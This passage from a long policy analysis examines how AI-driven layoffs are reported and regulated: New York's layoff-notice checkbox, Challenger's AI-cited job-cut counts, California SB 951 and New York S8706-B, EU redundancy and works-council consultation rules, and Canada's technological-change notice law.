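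Legislators never amended the statute to match the form, so "technological innovation or automation" has no legal definition. Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory, but the National Law Review suggests that employers may not know whether they have to answer, or whether the box applies when technology was only one of several causes. An employer with falling sales and new software could give falling sales as the reason and believe it had answered truthfully. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the checkbox would mean little without clear guidance.

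Still, the zero could be close to the truth. If one filing employer in 100 had cut jobs because of automation, and all of them answered honestly, there would be about a one-in-five chance of getting no ticks from 162 employers. If the share had been one in 20, the chance would be below one in 1,000. So the employers could all have answered honestly if such cuts were rare, but not if they were common.

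Two surveys suggest that layoffs due to AI were rare in 2025. Very few businesses in New York and northern New Jersey reported any in an August survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to its blog Liberty Street Economics. More were retraining staff, and some had scaled back hiring. In a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff, though workers often don't know why their employer cut jobs.

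### What companies announce in public

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts in the United States. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 of the cuts announced between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694. The firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023, and the totals in its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) imply only about 17,000 such cuts in 2023 and 2024 together.

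The firm collects layoff announcements, partly from notices that employers file with state labour departments, and sorts them by industry, place and reason (CME Group, 2026). The reasons are the ones employers give (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026), and the firm does not independently measure what caused each cut. The count is therefore a good record of how often companies publicly blame AI, but a much weaker guide to how many jobs AI has replaced.

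A few large announcements can change the figure substantially. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and for fewer than 10,000 from August to October combined. They cited it for about 21,000 in November, judging by the 28 per cent share in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). May and November together account for about two-fifths of the year's figure.

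AI's share of all cuts also rose because the total fell. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that the firm attributed to the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Those cuts were not repeated in 2026, and announced cuts in the first 11 months were 41 per cent lower than a year earlier. As a result, AI's share of the total grew more than four times, while the number of cuts blamed on AI grew 2.6 times.

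### Why the two records differ

In the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationwide blamed AI for just under 5 per cent of announced job cuts. The same share of the workers in New York's notices would be about 1,300 people. One or two companies could account for that many, so New York could have recorded none by chance if the companies blaming AI were cutting staff elsewhere. Chance is a less plausible explanation for 2026, when the national share was four times as high, but most of the New York evidence predates that rise.

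The two sources also record job cuts at different stages. A company files a notice when it has a date and a list of jobs, but it can announce cuts years earlier. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some of those posts may disappear through retirements and resignations, which require no notice. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm behind the report, said that they and insurers were linking AI to long-term plans.

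The best test would be to compare what each company told the state with what it told everyone else, using layoffs that appear in both records. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Without it, the gap between zero and 142,393 is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that any particular employer gave two different answers about the same layoff.

### Reasons to hide AI, and reasons to name it

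Investors like companies that use AI well, and some companies have told them that AI led to staff cuts. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, reduced its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and credited AI in a letter to shareholders, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Oracle told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that adopting AI had already led to staff reductions. Its workforce had shrunk by about 21,000 over the year, but Oracle made the statement about AI separately and did not say how many of the reductions were due to it.

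A company can have this motive even when AI had little to do with the cut, because efficiency sounds better than weak sales. Resume.org, a website, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers, and 59 per cent said they stressed AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 951, the state's new law on AI layoffs. Such online surveys are not very reliable, and hiring managers do not usually write company announcements. But even if the true figure were half as high, AI would have played a smaller part in many of the cuts in Challenger's count than employers said.

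Employers have reasons not to name AI as the cause of layoffs on a state form. Customers and remaining staff may resent a company that replaces people with software, and a union can use a written admission to demand talks about the next system. A notice can also be evidence in court. For instance, an employer that had named a planned software project as the cause would struggle to use the exception for unforeseeable events.

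Employers also have reason to worry that the state might later use their answers against them. The first version of Senator Michelle Hinchey's New York reporting bill included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. Another New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would bar employers that broke its rules from state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. Neither is law, but a cautious company lawyer would still avoid being among the first to name AI as the cause. In France, by contrast, an employer must give an economic ground for redundancies and the labour code lists technological change as one, so Infopro had a legal reason to name the AI that was replacing its copy editors.

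All of this could explain why employers do not name AI on the New York form. That explanation is still an inference, because employers with nothing to report would not name AI either.

### An honest answer is hard too

Suppose an insurer employs 500 people who each process 10 claims a day. Claims fall from 5,000 a day to 4,000, and in the same year new software lets each person process 12.5. The insurer needs only 320 people, so it cuts 180 jobs. How many of those did the software remove?

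If only claims had fallen, the insurer would have needed 400 people, so the software accounts for the other 80 lost jobs. If the insurer had only adopted the software, it would also have needed 400, so the software accounts for 100 lost jobs. Both counts are correct. The insurer could reasonably report zero if it must count jobs lost wholly to AI, and 180 if it must count jobs lost partly to AI.

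Most cases probably resemble the insurer's more than that of a call centre taken over by a chatbot. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them, so employers would report inconsistently. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier added that without a standard way to measure the effect, totals across companies could mislead lawmakers. State senator George Borrello asked what an employer should report if it uses ChatGPT for its advertising and never hires a marketer, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*.

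AI can also lead to layoffs without taking over anyone's tasks. A company might lay off staff to fund AI investment, or merge two departments because new software makes them easier to run together. Gallup warned that its 1 per cent figure might understate such indirect effects.

Trackers get different results partly because they handle these cases differently. SkillSyncer, another tracker, recorded 267 layoff events in the first half of 2026, and employers named AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56 per cent of them. In Challenger's figures, AI accounted for 24 per cent of announced job cuts through July. The two percentages could not match exactly because SkillSyncer counts events and Challenger counts jobs, but a tracker that includes any contributing cause will also find more AI layoffs than one that includes only the main cause.

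### How the newer rules word the question

The insurer's answer would depend on which law it had to follow.

| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Required link to technology | What the employer reports | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Automation contributed, but there is no legal definition | A ticked box and the type of technology | 90 days before the layoff |
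| California SB 951 | Signed 30 September 2026 | "In whole or in substantial part" | Number, type and location of jobs, functions automated, type of system | 60 days before the layoff |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Connected to AI or other technological change | Whether the link exists | In the layoff notice |
| New York S8706-B | Passed, not yet signed | "In full or in part" | Estimates of people displaced, people hired, hours changed and posts left unfilled | By 1 March, for the previous year |
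| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | AI-related | Layoffs and, its sponsors say, changes in hiring and retraining | In reports to the Department of Labor |

California's wording is the most demanding of the state rules, because a minor contribution from AI does not count. But the enacted text of SB 951 doesn't define "substantial", so the insurer's lawyers would have to decide whether 80 or 100 jobs out of 180 qualified. An employer who decides that AI was a substantial cause must state at the top of its notice that it is for a technology displacement. The state must publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly statewide total. Publishing them makes the data more useful but also gives employers a reason to decide that AI's part was not substantial.

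S8706-B, New York's annual reporting bill, would cover much more, because any contribution from AI counts and the estimates include jobs left unfilled after workers leave. It wouldn't cover new jobs that a growing company never created. The New York State Senate text also doesn't limit the estimates to jobs in New York, so two national companies could count different sets of jobs unless the Department of Labor specifies which to include.

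S8706-B sets a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to report, with 90 days to correct the failure, but no separate penalty for a poor estimate. The state's annual report would give combined figures by industry, region and size of business, which protects individual companies from bad publicity. Employers might answer more frankly as a result, but outsiders could not compare a company's estimate with what it told its shareholders.

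Connecticut's rule is closer to New York's checkbox, and it is too new to have produced useful results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The federal bill would put companies and federal agencies under one national reporting system, which would at least remove differences between states.

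### What California's bill lost

SB 951 began as a separate law on displacement, with worker protections and a reporting requirement. The final version instead added to the state's existing layoff notice. This history comes from the bill versions recorded by CalMatters, the law firm Ogletree's account of the early draft, and the Assembly's analysis.

| | Early draft, spring 2026 | Late June 2026 | Signed law |
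|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers, or 25% of the workforce if fewer | 50 workers in 30 days | 50 workers in 30 days |
| Notice | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Link to technology | In whole or primarily | In whole | In whole or in substantial part |
| Limits on dismissing affected workers during the notice period | Yes | Yes | No |
| First claim on other jobs at the company | At employers with over 100 workers | At employers with over 100 workers | No |
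| Notice when hiring for a job ends permanently | Yes | Yes | No, only a state study |

The June version also covered independent contractors and public employers, including the state itself, and would have required employers to name the company that supplied the AI. Legislators removed all of these provisions. They broadened the bill in only one respect, the required link to technology. Under the June wording, an employer could have avoided the duty by pointing to any other cause, however small, and an Assembly committee widened that wording in July. The final bill passed on 31 August, by 56 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 10 in the Senate.

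Losing the hiring notice probably matters most for measuring displacement, because attrition may never trigger California's layoff law, as a lawyer warned in Reuters (2026). The state's Employment Development Department must instead report to legislators by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The law requires the report to contain only "one or more" of four items, which include recommendations for a future hiring notice and a summary of existing research, so the department could comply with a literature review alone.

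### When the rules take effect

Giella gives July 2027 as the start date for SB 951. The signed text contains no start date, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, which would be 1 January 2027. A California Senate fiscal analysis from May also used that date, though it covered an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill. It included the department's warning that its computer systems might not be ready by then. Unless another law postpones the duty, employers should expect it to begin in January 2027.

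In June 2026, the New York Senate passed S8706-B by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly passed it by 105 to 35. Its sponsors and several unions were still urging Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). By 23 November she had signed 40 bills from her latest batch and vetoed 21, but S8706-B is not among those Clark highlights in *Full list* (2026). Giella's December survey of state rules doesn't include it as law either. The bill therefore still seems to be awaiting her decision, which is due by the end of the year.

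Hochul's record gives both supporters and critics of S8706-B some hope. She proposed the New York box herself, and she often signs a bill after legislators agree to amend it the following year. But in November she vetoed a requirement for AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Critics say S8706-B also treats very different uses of AI alike. If she signs it unchanged, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027 and will cover 2026, so employers will have to estimate effects that many did not track at the time.

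### Reports on decisions already made

None of the five rules in the first table requires an employer to estimate job losses when it buys or installs an AI system. A notice in New York or California comes after the employer has chosen whom to dismiss. Under S8706-B, a company that replaced a worker with AI in January 2026 would report the loss by March 2027, and the state would publish the combined figures by the end of June, about 17 months after the worker left.

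The Automation Displacement Protection Act would do more for the people affected. Employers with 50 or more full-time staff would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the supplier, and workers would get a 90-day transition with continued pay or retraining. The act would also add up job losses over 12 months, so employers would find it harder to avoid the duty by spreading cuts out. But the employer would already have decided to automate, and nobody would have a right to be consulted on that decision.

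## Do European consultation rules change redundancy decisions?

In the European Union, an employer planning large job cuts must discuss them with workers' representatives before it dismisses anyone. These talks often delay the cuts and improve the terms on which people leave. There is little evidence that they reduce the number of jobs lost, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing employers under the rules with similar employers outside them.

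Three EU directives set the minimum that each member state must write into its own law.

| Directive | Which employers | When the duty starts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Redundancies (98/59/EC) | Those planning, for example, 20 or more redundancies within 90 days | When they are "contemplating" the cuts | Give reasons, numbers and types of job in writing, seek agreement, notify a public authority |
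| Information and Consultation (2002/14/EC) | Companies with at least 50 staff, or workplaces with at least 20, as each country chooses | All the time, and before major changes to how people work | Share the likely development of the business and of employment, and consult on threats to jobs |
| European Works Councils (2009/38/EC) | Multinationals with at least 1,000 staff in the member states and 150 in each of two | When management considers a measure that crosses borders | Inform and consult a council of representatives from several countries |

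The Collective Redundancies Directive comes closest to requiring a job-impact assessment, since the employer must state how many people it plans to dismiss and in which categories. Consultation must cover ways to avoid the redundancies, reduce their number or soften their effects. The employer must aim for an agreement but doesn't have to reach one. Dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days after the employer notifies the public authority.

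The directive's weak point is the word "contemplating", which determines when an employer must start consulting. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Fujitsu Siemens factory in Finland, that a subsidiary must start consulting once a strategic decision, possibly made by its parent company, forces it to consider redundancies. An employer can therefore obey the directive and still start consulting after the most important decision has been made.

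The Information and Consultation Directive should fill that gap, because it applies before anyone has proposed a redundancy. Addison and Teixeira (2018) write in *What Do Workers Want?* that it covers the structure of employment and decisions that might materially change how people work. They add that member states have considerable freedom in applying it, so workers' rights vary widely.

European works councils exist because companies can play one country's workers against another's. In 1993 Hoover kept a Scottish factory open in return for worse conditions and closed a French one with about 700 workers, according to *Is there more than coffee for European Works Councils?* (De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski, 2020). The outcry helped break a long deadlock over the first directive, which the EU passed in 1994. A company gets a council only if management starts the process or 100 workers from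 at least two countries ask for it, and only about half of the eligible companies have one.

### Renault's closure of Vilvoorde

On 27 February 1997 the French carmaker Renault announced that it would close its plant at Vilvoorde, near Brussels, which employed about 3,100 people. Renault had not consulted the plant's representatives or its own European works council.

Workers challenged the closure under two of the three layers of rules. Belgium already had rules on collective redundancies under an earlier version of the 1998 directive, and in early April a Brussels labour court found that Renault had broken its duty to consult. A day later, a French court in Nanterre ordered Renault not to carry out the closure until it had consulted its European works council. An appeal court in Versailles upheld that order in May.

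Renault then held the consultation, confirmed the closure and stopped making cars at Vilvoorde that summer. The courts had delayed the closure but had no power to forbid it. Unions and management negotiated a social plan for the workforce, so the dispute may have improved the terms. The number of jobs at stake hardly featured in the rulings, because the judges had to decide only whether Renault had followed the procedure.

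Renault's closure of its Vilvoorde plant was one of the reasons the EU adopted the Information and Consultation Directive. If the directive had been in force, Renault would have had to discuss the plant's employment prospects with the workers' representatives before it settled on the closure. That might have given them time to propose an alternative, but Renault would still have had the final say. Belgium responded to the closure in 1998 with a law known as the Renault law, which requires employers to announce and consult on any intention to make collective redundancies before they decide.

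### When councils hear about job cuts

Several studies have examined whether European works councils learn of a restructuring in time to influence it. In 2005, Jeremy Waddington of the University of Manchester surveyed 473 employee representatives, and in 2008, consultants studied 45 restructurings at companies with councils. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008) reports both. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2018) adds interviews by another consultancy, ICF, and a study of managers by the Catholic University of Leuven.

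The largest survey is the 2018 one by the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research body linked to the unions. ETUI contacted 5,099 representatives, and 1,635 of them, at 365 councils, responded (De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński 2020, *EBR und SEBR Umfrage 2018*).

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 473 employee representatives | On restructuring, 20% said management consulted the council before the decision was final, 30% before it was public, 20% after that and 30% never |
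| 2008 | Both sides, on 45 restructurings | In 38% of cases the council heard when the board did, in 18% before the press release, in 20% along with the press, in 20% later than the press and in 4% never |
| 2016, ICF | Employee representatives | 26% said management consulted the council before it decided |
| 2016, Leuven | Managers | 72% said the council heard after the strategic decision but before management carried it out |
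| 2018 | 1,635 employee representatives | About one in five said they generally heard before the final decision |

In the 2008 survey, "before the press release" mostly meant a few hours before.

The survey behind the 2018 result asked whether the council usually heard of proposed measures before the final decision, between the decision and its implementation, during implementation or afterwards. De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski report that only one in five respondents thinks representatives are generally "informed or consulted before the final decisions are taken". Their ETUI colleague Marcus Meyer reports the same finding as "informed and consulted" in *Strengthening democracy at work* (2023). A representative who was told of a plan but never asked for an opinion would fit the first wording but not the second, so the share whom management consulted before the final decision could be lower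 than a fifth.

About a third of those contacted for the survey in 2018 replied, and the researchers had contact details for only 505 of the 846 councils they tried to reach. The councils they couldn't reach are probably less active, so the survey may make the average council look better than it is. The ICF figure rests on a small group. If it came from the 37 council members the consultants interviewed about the 2009 rules, 26 per cent is about ten people.

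Even so, the finding that most councils hear about decisions late is fairly secure, because managers agree with it. Managers have good reason to present their consultation as timely, yet nearly three-quarters of those in the Leuven study, which employers' organisations helped to fund, said it came after the strategic decision. Jagodziński (2016), in *European Works Councils*, reports that the answers of the 56 managers responsible for councils whom Waddington (2016) interviewed also matched those of the employees.

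The timing of consultation doesn't seem to have improved much. In 2005, about a fifth of representatives reported being consulted before the final decision, and in 2018 about a fifth reported being informed or consulted by that point. The 2005 question was about restructuring and the 2018 question was about practice in general, so the comparison could miss a small change in either direction. However, members in 2018 were more satisfied with the information they received and met more often than members surveyed about ten years earlier.

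These surveys measure when councils hear of a decision, but not how many jobs are saved. A council consulted late is unlikely to have changed the decision to restructure, but it could still affect how many people leave and on what terms.

### Employment forecasts at council meetings

A European works council's standard agenda includes the likely trend of employment, so in principle the council receives a forecast even when no cuts are planned. Waddington (2006) tested this in *Contesting the Development of European Works Councils in the Chemicals Sector* by sending questionnaires to 793 representatives at 39 companies. The 250 who replied described how management had dealt with each agenda item.

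| Subject | Not raised | Raised, but information useless | Useful information, no consultation | Useful information and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures or cutbacks | 11% | 8% | 41% | 40% |
| Employment forecasts | 31% | 11% | 43% | 15% |
| New technology policy | 37% | 12% | 37% | 13% |

Representatives were much more likely to have a real discussion about a closure than about the forecasts or technology plans that might have warned them of it. Information counted as useful if it came in a suitable form and early enough to assess, so more than 40 per cent of representatives had no employment forecast they could work with. The survey didn't cover whether the forecasts were accurate, and nobody seems to have compared forecasts given to councils with later job numbers.

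Part of the reason may be that representatives didn't press for them. Management was more likely than employees to put most of these subjects on the agenda, with closures one of two exceptions. On a scale from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective), representatives rated their councils 4.0 for helping them understand the company and 2.55 for influencing management's decisions. These answers are two decades old and come from one sector, but that sector was well organised, so councils elsewhere probably had no more influence.

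### Has consultation reduced the number of job cuts?

Only 20 per cent of the company and employee representatives in the 2008 study thought consulting the council had affected how management carried out a restructuring. A decade later, the European Commission reported in its evaluation that most managers at newly established councils said consultation had not changed the decision. Almost 40 per cent of the employee representatives who had taken part in a consultation said it had changed nothing in the employer's restructuring plans. The rest may include people who saw a change and people who couldn't tell, and the Commission didn't report how many jobs any change involved.

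In the Leuven study, nearly 40 per cent of managers at companies fully under the directive thought that their council affected restructuring, compared with fewer than 20 per cent at companies with older, exempt agreements. The difference could mean that stronger legal rights give councils more influence, but the study involved only about 56 interviews. The companies under the directive were also more likely to inform their councils after the strategic decision (81 per cent against 62 per cent), which makes that explanation less likely.

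Neither these studies nor Eurofound's case studies have a comparison group, so they can't show how many jobs consultation saved. Comparing companies that have a council with eligible companies that don't would be a start, but it would need care because companies with councils are larger and operate in more countries.

In most individual cases where worker representatives had some leverage, consultation softened job cuts rather than preventing them. At thyssenkrupp's steel plant in Dortmund, the cuts went ahead, but union involvement helped to rule out forced dismissals, spread the cuts over time and retrain people for other roles, according to Eurofound's *Restructuring* (2019). Eurofound credits Germany's tradition of co-determination, which gives workers stronger rights than EU law requires, so the case is weak evidence of what consultation achieves on its own.

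Nokia's closure of its phone factory in Bochum, Germany, in 2008 shows how much redundancy terms can change. All 2,300 workers lost their jobs at the plant, but Nokia spent €200 million on the closure instead of the €80 million it had expected. The average cost per worker rose from about €35,000 to about €87,000. Politicians had called for a boycott of Nokia's phones, so the increase can't be attributed to consultation alone.

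General Motors is a more plausible case of prevention. Jagodziński cites it as a company where the council helped prevent closures by sharing work between factories and countries. In 2004, for example, when GM planned to cut up to 12,000 jobs in Europe, an agreement with worker representatives ruled out plant closures, although thousands of workers left through voluntary schemes. GM later closed plants in Portugal, Belgium and Germany, so some factories were saved only for a few years. Work sharing also makes it harder to count the jobs saved, because a job kept in one country may mean fewer hours in another.

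Courts have occasionally cancelled redundancies rather than only delaying them. When Coca-Cola's Spanish bottler closed several plants in 2014, Spanish judges annulled the dismissals, partly because of how the company had treated a strike. The plant at Fuenlabrada, near Madrid, reopened as a logistics centre in 2015, and some of the dismissed workers returned. The European Commission's evaluation lists this among cases in which Spanish courts required consultation to offer a genuine chance to discuss alternatives. Those workers regained jobs because a court could cancel the dismissals, a power that judges in many countries lack when an employer fails to consult.

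### What it costs to skip consultation

The penalty for ignoring a European works council is usually small. Meyer puts the average maximum fine across the EU at €33,170. When a German court found that the car-parts maker Visteon had not consulted its council properly, it fined the company €15,000 but couldn't suspend the plan, because German law provided only for a fine. The consultants estimated in 2008 that an ordinary annual council meeting cost companies about €101,000 on average, including staff time, which is more than six times Visteon's fine.

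Delay is a more serious threat than a fine, but how serious depends on the country. French courts can stop a company from proceeding, as they did with Renault. Eurofound (2015) suggests that courts could suspend local consultation when a company has bypassed its European works council, which would also delay the redundancies. In Britain, an appeal tribunal ruled in 2019 that the software company Oracle didn't have to wait for its council's opinion before reorganising (Burns, 2019, *EAT decides that transnational employers can make business changes*).

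Britain punishes failures to consult on collective redundancies more heavily. It kept these rules after leaving the EU, and they apply to the same cuts of 20 or more jobs that employers must report on form HR1. If an employer doesn't consult properly, a tribunal can make it pay each affected worker a protective award. The maximum was 90 days' pay until April 2026, when the Employment Rights Act 2025 raised it to 180 days. The amount depends on how serious the failure was, not on what the worker lost, and tribunals start from the maximum when an employer hasn't consulted at all.

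A company that wants to dismiss 100 people who each earn £700 a week would pay each of them £4,500 in wages during the 45 days of consultation before the first dismissal. Skipping consultation could cost up to £9,000 a worker, or £900,000 in total, under the old maximum, and can now cost up to £18,000 a worker, or £1.8 million. A company that consults also gets 45 days' work, so the real difference in cost is larger.

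P&O Ferries showed in March 2022 that an employer might pay compensation rather than consult. It dismissed 786 seafarers without warning, and its chief executive told members of Parliament that the company knew it had to consult the unions and had chosen not to. The compensation it offered included 13 weeks' pay for the missing consultation, about the 90-day maximum. A 180-day limit would have doubled that payment. The higher limit might deter a company with less to gain, but the award doesn't reinstate anyone, so an employer in a hurry can still include it in the cost of the plan.

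### What the 2025 directive changes

The EU has now revised the rules on European works councils, but most of the changes won't apply until 2029. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) makes these main changes:

| | 2009 rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border matters | Those that concern the whole company, or sites in two countries | Also measures in one country whose consequences can reasonably be expected to affect workers in another |
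| Reply to the council's opinion | A reasoned response under the default rules, which few councils use | A reasoned written response for every council under the directive, before management decides |
| Penalties | Effective, dissuasive and proportionate, with no minimum | Dissuasive fines that take account of turnover, or are equally deterrent |
| Agreements from before the first directive | Exempt | Workers can ask for a council under the directive |
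| Default number of meetings | One a year | Two a year, in person |

Member states must pass the necessary laws by 1 January 2028 and apply most of them from 2 January 2029. The exemptions end a year earlier, on 2 January 2028.

The wider definition should help with automation, since a system installed in one country can remove work in another. A French court once rejected a council's claim that the transport company Transdev should have consulted it on a payment connected with a subsidiary's insolvency. The court held that any effect on the wider European workforce was still an unproven hypothesis. Under the new wording, representatives will only have to show that management could reasonably expect workers elsewhere to suffer, even if none have yet. The right to consultation therefore depends on a forecast. A company that honestly expects no effect abroad may not have to consult its council,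 and one that makes a careless forecast could also avoid consultation unless the council challenges it in court.

Under the default rules, the council's subjects also include the likely trend of employment, new working methods and restructuring linked to the "digital transition". The directive doesn't require a figure for the jobs at stake, or a later check on whether management's expectations were right. Management can withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the business, but it must explain why.

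Councils still have no veto. Management must respond to their opinion but can reject it and proceed. It doesn't have to respond at all unless the opinion arrives within a reasonable time, a limit the directive leaves flexible so that management can make urgent decisions faster.

Unions wanted much more. The European Trade Union Confederation called for workers to have a say "before any important decisions are made" (ETUC, 2021). Dennis Radtke, the member of the European Parliament who led the push for reform, proposed court powers to suspend decisions that companies had made without consultation, and fines of up to 4 per cent of global turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the average in the 2008 study, the fine could reach €800 million. According to Hayes and Wild, in *The 2025 European Works Council Directive*, Parliament dropped both proposals to get an agreement.

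Hayes and Wild, who advise employers, argue that the councils were already working well. They count just over 200 court cases in 30 years, against roughly 75,000 meetings, and cite a 2023 survey of about 100 mostly American companies in which 70 per cent called their council cooperative and 80 per cent saw no reason to change anything. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, likewise called the 2009 rules fit for purpose in its paper *European Works Councils*. But one would also expect few lawsuits when a successful claim brings only a €15,000 fine, and employers may be content because the councils seldom obstruct a decision.

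The employers' network CRF expects the new rules to make consultation start earlier, take longer and demand more of managers' time (*EWC Reform in Action*, 2026). If CRF is right, councils will have a better chance of changing a plan while management is still forming it. How often they succeed will depend heavily on the fines that each country sets by 2028, because a company that faces a fine of only €15,000 for ignoring its council has little reason to wait for the council's opinion.

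## Have duties triggered by new technology worked better?

Consultation on redundancies tends to start after the employer has made the most important decision. A duty triggered by new technology ought to apply earlier, while the plan can still change. Norway, Canada, Britain and Belgium all introduced such duties between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, some by law and some by collective agreement. Canada's law comes closest to requiring a job-impact assessment. Its first 15 years are well documented, and unions almost never managed to use it in that time.

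### What Canadian employers must tell the union

Canada's federal labour law covers industries such as airlines, railways and telecommunications, while the provinces regulate most other employers. The federal law has included rules on technological change since 1972, and they are now sections 51 to 55 of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985).

An employer with a collective agreement must warn the union at least 120 days before a technological change that is likely to affect the terms or security of employment of a "significant number" of the workers it covers. The notice must describe the technology, give the date of the change, and state roughly how many workers it is likely to affect, what type of workers they are, and how it is likely to affect them. If the union asks, the employer must also explain its reasons and name the people it expects the change to affect first. California's new layoff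 notice will cover some of the same information, but only once the employer has decided to dismiss people.

A railway that wants to switch on new dispatching software on 1 September must give notice by 4 May. The union then has 30 days to ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen the collective agreement. Once the union applies, the railway can't switch on the software until the board refuses, the two sides reach a deal, or a strike or lockout becomes legal. Strikes are normally illegal while an agreement is in force, so permission would give the union bargaining power it would otherwise have to wait years for.

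If the railway gives no notice, the board can halt the change for up to 120 days and order the railway to reinstate displaced workers with back pay. These are much stronger sanctions than the €15,000 fine Visteon paid for bypassing its European works council.

However, employers have several ways around these rules. The rules don't apply if the employer described the change to the union in time for the last round of bargaining, or if the collective agreement has its own procedure for settling such disputes during its term. The two sides can also agree that the rules won't apply if their agreement includes some help for the affected workers, but the Code sets no minimum for that help.

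The employer is also the first to judge whether a change will affect a significant number of workers. If it expects little effect, it won't send a notice, and the union has 30 days to complain to the board from when it knew or should have known that the employer had failed to give notice. Europe's revised rules on works councils similarly make the duty to share a forecast depend on what the employer itself expects.

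### One success in about 25 applications

The best account of how the rules worked is *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada* (Peirce, 1987), a paper for the Economic Council of Canada, which advised the federal government. It compares the federal law with similar laws that Manitoba, Saskatchewan and British Columbia passed soon afterward.

| Jurisdiction | Applications to the labour board | Outcome |
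|---|---|---|
| Federal | About 25 from 1973 to 1987 | One accepted |
| Manitoba | None | None |
| Saskatchewan | 17 by 1985 | None accepted |
| British Columbia | 9 | 4 resolved in the union's favour |

The one federal success, in 1984, concerned a grain terminal at Prince Rupert, on the Pacific coast. Staff at the old terminal had used a blackboard to record what was in each bin. The new one ran almost entirely by computer and needed nearly three-quarters fewer workers. The board's vice-chairman compared the move to going from the horse and buggy to the jet age. The union won the argument but gained very little, because the board did not make the employer give any further notice.

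The board's files record disputes, so they would miss an employer that gave proper notice and settled privately with its union. A survey of about 1,000 establishments suggests that this sort of bargaining was fairly common. Over five years, 80 per cent of unionised establishments introduced new technology and 46 per cent negotiated over it, so more than four in ten of those that introduced it did so without negotiating.

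Unions were partly responsible. When they asked for clauses on technology, they won 77 of 135 demands (57 per cent), counting separately each type of request, such as notice, training, job security and joint committees. Unions probably asked mainly where they expected to succeed, so the rate would have been lower if they had all tried. But only 31 establishments in the survey reported a demand for advance notice, which suggests many unions gave the subject a low priority.

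Employers were often hostile too. An Ontario task force asked firms what role workers should have when new technology arrives. In five of the nine manufacturing industries it covered, at least a quarter of firms said workers should have none.

### When software did not count as technology

A union first had to show that a technological change had taken place. Under the Code's definition, the employer must introduce equipment or material of a different kind from what it used before and, as a direct result, change how it works. A reorganisation without new equipment or material doesn't count, however many jobs it removes.

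Software fits this definition badly, as two disputes under collective agreements showed. In the mid-1980s Canada Post found a way for its machines to sort letters that had no postal code. Staff assigned these letters a dummy code for the destination city, which removed a stage of sorting by hand. The union argued that this was a technological change and that management owed it 120 days' notice under their agreement. The arbitrator, Kenneth Swan, disagreed, ruling that reprogramming the machines and adding some bins did not amount to introducing new or modified equipment.

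The University of Toronto's library had a stronger agreement, with notice, consultation, retraining and a job guarantee for all regular staff. In 1983 the library laid off six workers after changing its software. An arbitrator ruled that the guarantee did not protect them because new software was not a technological change under the agreement, even though the agreement did not define the term.

Some arbitrators took a broader view. In another Canada Post case, Rodrigue Blouin held that a change in how people worked could trigger the duty even without new machines. But Peirce found that such decisions were exceptions.

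These rulings are more than 40 years old, and a board today might well treat a large language model as a new kind of material. An AI feature that arrives in an update to software the employer already uses is a harder case. Infopro's management told staff representatives that its AI tool was only an improved Word, an argument that would fit the Canadian definition well.

### Too few workers, or too many causes

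A union that proved a change had taken place still had to show that the change affected a significant number of workers. The federal government can define "significant" by regulation, but in the 1980s only Saskatchewan had set a figure. In firms there with more than 30 employees, the change had to affect at least 20 per cent of the workforce, so a company with 500 staff could remove 99 jobs without reaching the threshold. Four of Saskatchewan's 17 applications failed because they did not meet it.

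Without a set figure for how many layoffs counted as significant, the result depended on which group of workers the board compared them with. In 1985 Manitoba Pool Elevators, a grain company, computerized its record-keeping and laid off more than half of its clerical group. The federal board accepted that this was a technological change. But the layoffs came to only about 4 per cent of everyone under the collective agreement, most of whom did other work, and the board did not consider that significant. Automation often removes one occupation from a large company, so a test based on the whole workforce will miss many of its clearest effects.

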